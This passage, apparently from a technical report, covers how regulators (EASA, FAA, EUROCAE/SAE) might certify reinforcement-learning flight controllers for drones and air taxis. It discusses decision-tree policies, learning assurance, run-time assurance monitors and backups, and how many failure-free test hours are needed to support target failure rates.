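A policy that is readable by design does not need these tests. Saulières lists 10 studies that train a decision tree directly as the policy and 17 that train a tree to imitate another policy, including Guo and Wei's study on aircraft separation. An imitation can also be readable by design if the engineer installs the tree in the aircraft in place of the network. The engineer then has to check that the tree flies safely, but not that it matches the network.

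If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, their average rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose 1% of decisions are urgent, and the tree disagrees with the network on half of those but on no others. It then agrees with the network 99.5% of the time, yet half its explanations of urgent decisions are wrong. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately for urgent situations.

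A decision tree may also have to be very large to match a good policy. The designers of ACAS Xu tried decision trees that were too large for a person to read and still less accurate than a neural network. Accuracy here means agreement with the original table, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trees would cause more collisions.

The choice of inputs can make a decision tree much simpler. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number. If its inputs are distance and closing speed, it needs many comparisons to approximate the rule "slow down if the intruder will arrive within 20 seconds", because the distance covered in 20 seconds increases with speed. If the time to closest approach is an input, as in Groot and colleagues' study, the tree needs only one comparison.

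People can also write the rules by hand. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, outline Agent Mallard, a rules-based agent that plans ahead. They consider reinforcement learning hard to verify and explain, but they also criticise existing rules-based systems for rarely checking whether a plan remains safe when traffic does not develop as expected. Even a rule that a controller has read and agreed with may fail when an aircraft climbs more slowly than planned.

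## What regulators ask for, and how far the evidence reaches

Regulators can examine a filter, a proof or a readable rule, but they still have to decide how much evidence is enough. As of December 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has final rules for learned systems in aircraft, and the most advanced drafts leave reinforcement learning for later.

### Three frameworks in progress

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. The rules cover supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without such answers. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later (Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026. By September, EASA had not yet responded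 to them or published a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation (AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

EASA also issues non-binding concept papers that show applicants what the agency is likely to ask for. Europe has no rule on reinforcement learning, but in June EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds it, along with "advanced automation", in which the human may be far away or absent.

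The required evidence also depends on who makes the decisions. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that acts with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). A program that suggests headings to an air traffic controller is Level 1. A delivery drone that changes speed every second, with nobody watching each change, is probably Level 3, which the proposed rules don't cover either. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flying school, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

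The FAA is starting from individual applications instead. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen is learned AI, whatever the training method. According to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, the agency warns that a system that learns in service may get worse and lose its original level of safety.

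The third framework is a technical standard that both regulators could accept as a way to meet their rules. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, a US-based engineering society, are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It also goes no higher than level C on the *development assurance level* scale, which runs from A, the strictest, to E and sets how rigorously engineers must work. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level C is for those whose failure would have major but not life-threatening effects.

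The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

| | Reinforcement learning | Learning in flight | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Absent from the proposed rules, included in the draft guidance | Not allowed | Required for users and for engineers |
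| FAA roadmap | No separate treatment in its principles; a frozen policy is "learned" AI | Not ruled out, but needs its own assurance method | No set method; the designer must justify the system's behaviour |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Excluded | Excluded | Leaves human factors to a separate report |

The ban on learning in flight rules out the Citation controller. It would also rule out the canyon drone as tested, because its policy and its turbulence estimate both changed during flight. An engineer could freeze the policy, but it is less clear whether EASA would count updating the turbulence estimate as learning, since conventional controllers also adjust estimates in flight.

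EASA asks for two kinds of explanation, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes from the manufacturers' side. Pilots and controllers need information that helps them use the system, and engineers and certifiers need enough technical detail to justify its behaviour. EASA's definition requires the information to be reliable as well as understandable, so a clear saliency map that misrepresents the policy would not qualify. If engineers cannot fully explain a network, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use.

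### From the operating domain to monitoring in service

In conventional software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they can't do this with the weights of a neural network. EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, a documented process for finding and correcting errors in the data, the training and the finished model.

The first step is to define the *operational design domain*, the conditions the model has to handle. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central. For Zongo and Wei's delivery drones, the domain might include speeds of 7.5 to 36 m/s, two particular routes, up to five intruders within 500 m and position errors of up to 60 m. A sixth intruder within 500 m would be outside the domain until engineers added that case and tested it.

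Regulators also ask for requirements that someone can check without knowing the reward. Sharifi and colleagues' reward lets a shorter delay offset a small risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A requirement would instead set a maximum NMAC rate and treat delay separately, so a high training score would not count as compliance.

EASA then wants evidence that the data are accurate and represent the operating domain, with separate sets for training and testing. In reinforcement learning, the simulator produces most of the data, so engineers would need to compare its wind, sensor delays and traffic with measurements. The Citation team would have struggled to do this because it had no accurate models of the aircraft's sensors.

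Verification of the trained model includes tests on new data, tests with disturbed inputs and a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do outside its training data. Engineers must also show that moving the model to the onboard computer does not degrade it. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run, a traditional software check, loses its value for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage because nearly every neuron takes part in every calculation. They list mathematical proofs about networks among the methods that regulators and industry are exploring.

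Once the system is in service, EASA wants operators to track its performance, detect deviations and keep records for investigators. A drone operator could log the policy's observations and actions, and every intervention by a safety filter. If the manufacturer uses these records to retrain the policy, the FAA requires a new safety assessment for each version, according to the roadmap passage that Unmanned Airspace quotes.

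The FAA has a reservation about the joint standard, which is that it concentrates on how engineers develop a model and too little on the model they install. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six properties it wants to see measured:

- how closely the output matches the expected output
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
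- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Most of these suit a frozen policy, however it learned. The first one does not.

### Why reinforcement learning fits badly

Measuring how closely an output matches the expected one requires knowing the expected output. A person can mark the runway in a photograph. But nobody can label "slow down" as correct as confidently when a drone is 300 m from a merging point with traffic on both sides, because the result depends on what every aircraft does over the next minute. The reward is a score for what happened, which isn't enough to determine what the best action would have been.

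The data also change as the policy learns. Early in training, a drone brakes late and often comes close to others, so the simulator produces many emergencies. Once the policy learns to leave more room, emergencies become rare. An auditor who examined only the last million training steps might find almost no emergencies, which are the situations where correct decisions matter most. The full record would contain more of them, but they would come from an earlier policy that behaved differently.

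Unlike an image classifier, whose mistakes don't affect the next photograph, a policy that turns the wrong way changes what it observes next and may reach a state it never encountered in training. The error rate per decision is therefore a poor measure of a flight's risk, and the engineer has to test whole flights. When all the drones use the same policy, retraining it also changes the traffic around each drone, so the old test scenarios may no longer be representative.

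The ACAS Xu networks had a fixed set of labelled examples, the scores in the designers' table. An engineer could turn a policy trained by reinforcement learning into a supervised-learning problem by recording its actions in many situations and training a second network to copy them. This would give an auditor a labelled dataset, but the labels would show only what the first policy did, so a perfect copy of an unsafe policy would score 100%.

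The ACAS family is also a weaker precedent than it may appear. In its roadmap, the FAA gives ACAS X as an example of machine learning in aviation, but the system's designers computed its table from a known model instead of learning it from data.

### Guarding the policy with something simpler

If engineers cannot verify the policy to the required standard, they can try to make safety independent of it by using *run-time assurance*. A simple, verified component monitors the complex, unverified policy and takes over before the policy causes harm. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes the design. A monitor checks the aircraft's state or the policy's proposed action, a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and a backup controller flies the aircraft when the policy is not allowed to.

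The canyon drone follows this pattern closely, with its reachable-set check as the monitor and a conventional controller as the backup. In the Citation trials, the crew acted as the monitor and switched the learned controller off.

The certification argument is that the policy can then do anything at all without endangering the aircraft. For this to be true, engineers have to prove several things:

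- **The monitor** recognises every dangerous situation in the operating domain early enough, even with the worst permitted sensor error. It must not depend on a sensor whose failure would mislead the policy at the same time.
- **The switch** always works within a known time and goes to the backup if it fails. It must not flip back and forth so quickly that neither controller can fly properly.
- **The backup** can keep the aircraft safe from every state in which it might take over, until the flight ends or the policy can safely resume.

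A system can fail even when each part works as specified. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its backup controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop. The monitor and switch together take up to half a second, in which the drone travels another 10 m, so an engineer sets the monitor to react at 60 m. But the measured position can be wrong by 10 m. In the worst case, the drone is really 50 m away when the monitor reacts and 40 m away when it starts to brake, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. To allow for the position error, the engineer should have set the monitor to react at 70 m.

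For aircraft in traffic, the backup is the hardest part to prove safe. An air taxi in forward flight cannot simply stop, and Choi and colleagues' pairwise filter gives no guarantee when three aircraft meet. If every aircraft at a merge switches to its backup at once, the engineer must prove that the backups are safe together.

The quality of the policy still matters. The accident rate from failed rescues is the rate of takeovers multiplied by the probability that a takeover fails. To stay below one accident in a million flight hours, the backup must fail less than once in 100,000 takeovers if it takes over every 10 hours, or less than once in 100 if it takes over every 10,000 hours. The canyon drone's backup made more than a third of all decisions between the walls, and a filter that intervenes this often must almost never fail.

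It is not yet clear how much credit regulators will give this design. In conventional aircraft systems, independent protection can justify a lower assurance level for the part it protects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower the level of a machine-learning component merely because it is part of a larger system. An independent monitor with a proven backup is a better reason to lower it, but the applicant would have to persuade the agency.

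EASA's draft guidance includes a related idea called *delegated oversight*. It lets an independent system replace a human monitor, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. The draft would also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system shown to make flying safer overall, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

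### What clean tests can show

Suppose a policy completes n independent test flights without a failure. If its true probability of failure per flight is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 500 failure-free episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, so an operator making 1,000 flights a day could still have six failures a day. Most of the simulation studies in the previous sections used between 25 and 500 runs per condition, which is enough to compare two designs but far too few to show that either is safe enough to carry people.

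By the same reasoning, the number of failure-free hours needed to support a target failure rate per hour is 3 divided by that rate. The targets for air taxis come from EASA's special condition for small vertical-takeoff aircraft (SC-VTOL) and its accompanying means of compliance. In the category for carrying paying passengers or flying over cities, each kind of catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day.

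| Effect of the failure | Assurance level | Maximum rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 days |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 8 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 820 years |

Testing can therefore support a claim at level C within a reasonable time, but not at level A. EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at levels A and B sets a similar limit, though the agency cites a lack of experience and accepted assurance methods. Retraining the policy would also reset the count of test hours to zero, unless engineers can show that the earlier hours still apply.

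No manufacturer tests a conventional aircraft for three billion hours either. For hardware, engineers measure the failure rates of parts and combine them. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This does not work for two copies of one policy, because a situation that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. For conventional software, regulators rely on a rigorous development process rather than a failure rate, and learning assurance has to replace that process.

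### Shortening the test with simulation and proof

Most flight hours are uneventful, so engineers can save time by simulating only the dangerous parts. For example, a hypothetical air taxi has to avoid another aircraft once every 10 flight hours. To keep collisions below one in a billion hours, its policy may fail in at most one of 100 million encounters. Showing this takes 300 million simulated encounters without a failure. If each encounter lasts five minutes and the simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 processors need about 25 hours.

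The result depends on how closely the simulated encounters match real ones. If dangerous geometries are twice as common over the real city, the risk may be twice as high. The simulator may also omit a condition, such as an unusual gust between two towers. If an aircraft meets that condition once in 100,000 hours and crashes in 1% of these cases, the condition alone causes one crash in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target. More runs of the same simulator would never reveal this risk.

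Engineers who find a failure usually correct the policy and run the same tests again. After several rounds, a clean result may mean only that they have fitted the policy to those scenarios, so the formula applies only to tests on new scenarios.

A mathematical proof covers every case in a range, including those that random tests miss. Bak and Tran's search found collisions in which the ACAS Xu prototype networks turned an aircraft back into danger. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters would usually have missed these collisions. By the formula, a batch of that size with no collisions would have supported a correct claim that the failure rate was below two in a million encounters, even though the networks could still fail in this way.

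But a proof holds only if its assumptions about the aircraft and its surroundings are true, and engineers can check those assumptions only by measurement. Proof can still reduce the testing needed. If a filter is provably safe whenever position errors stay below 60 m, flight tests need to show only how often the error exceeds 60 m and what happens when it does, rather than cover every traffic situation. Even so, a claim of one failure in a billion hours would rest partly on assumptions that nobody has tested for that long.

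### What regulators have approved

There is no public record of a civil regulator approving a controller trained by reinforcement learning for passenger or delivery flights. Simpler learned systems have come closer to approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a low-risk function, classified as level D. The pilot makes every decision, and the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm.

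Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that Europe's first candidates for AI certification were systems that warn of a runway overrun or detect other aircraft. Neither job involves steering. But EASA does expect AI to be used in the jobs this report describes. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists detect and avoid and managing conflicts between drones among the possible uses.

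Aircraft without a pilot on board already make deliveries and have carried passengers, but regulators approved them on other grounds. The FAA approves US drone deliveries through air carrier certificates, exemptions from rules written for crewed aircraft, and limits on where and how each company may fly. In 2023, China's regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless aircraft, under special conditions written for that model. The aircraft follows pre-planned routes while staff monitor it from the ground.

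When the FAA certified the Matternet M2 delivery drone in 2022, it relied heavily on flight tests, which the drone had to complete without losing control, leaving its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. A frozen learned policy could attempt such a test, since the result depends on how the drone flies, not on how its software was developed. Passing would support a failure rate that might be acceptable for a small drone over thinly populated land, but not one nearly low enough for an air taxi.
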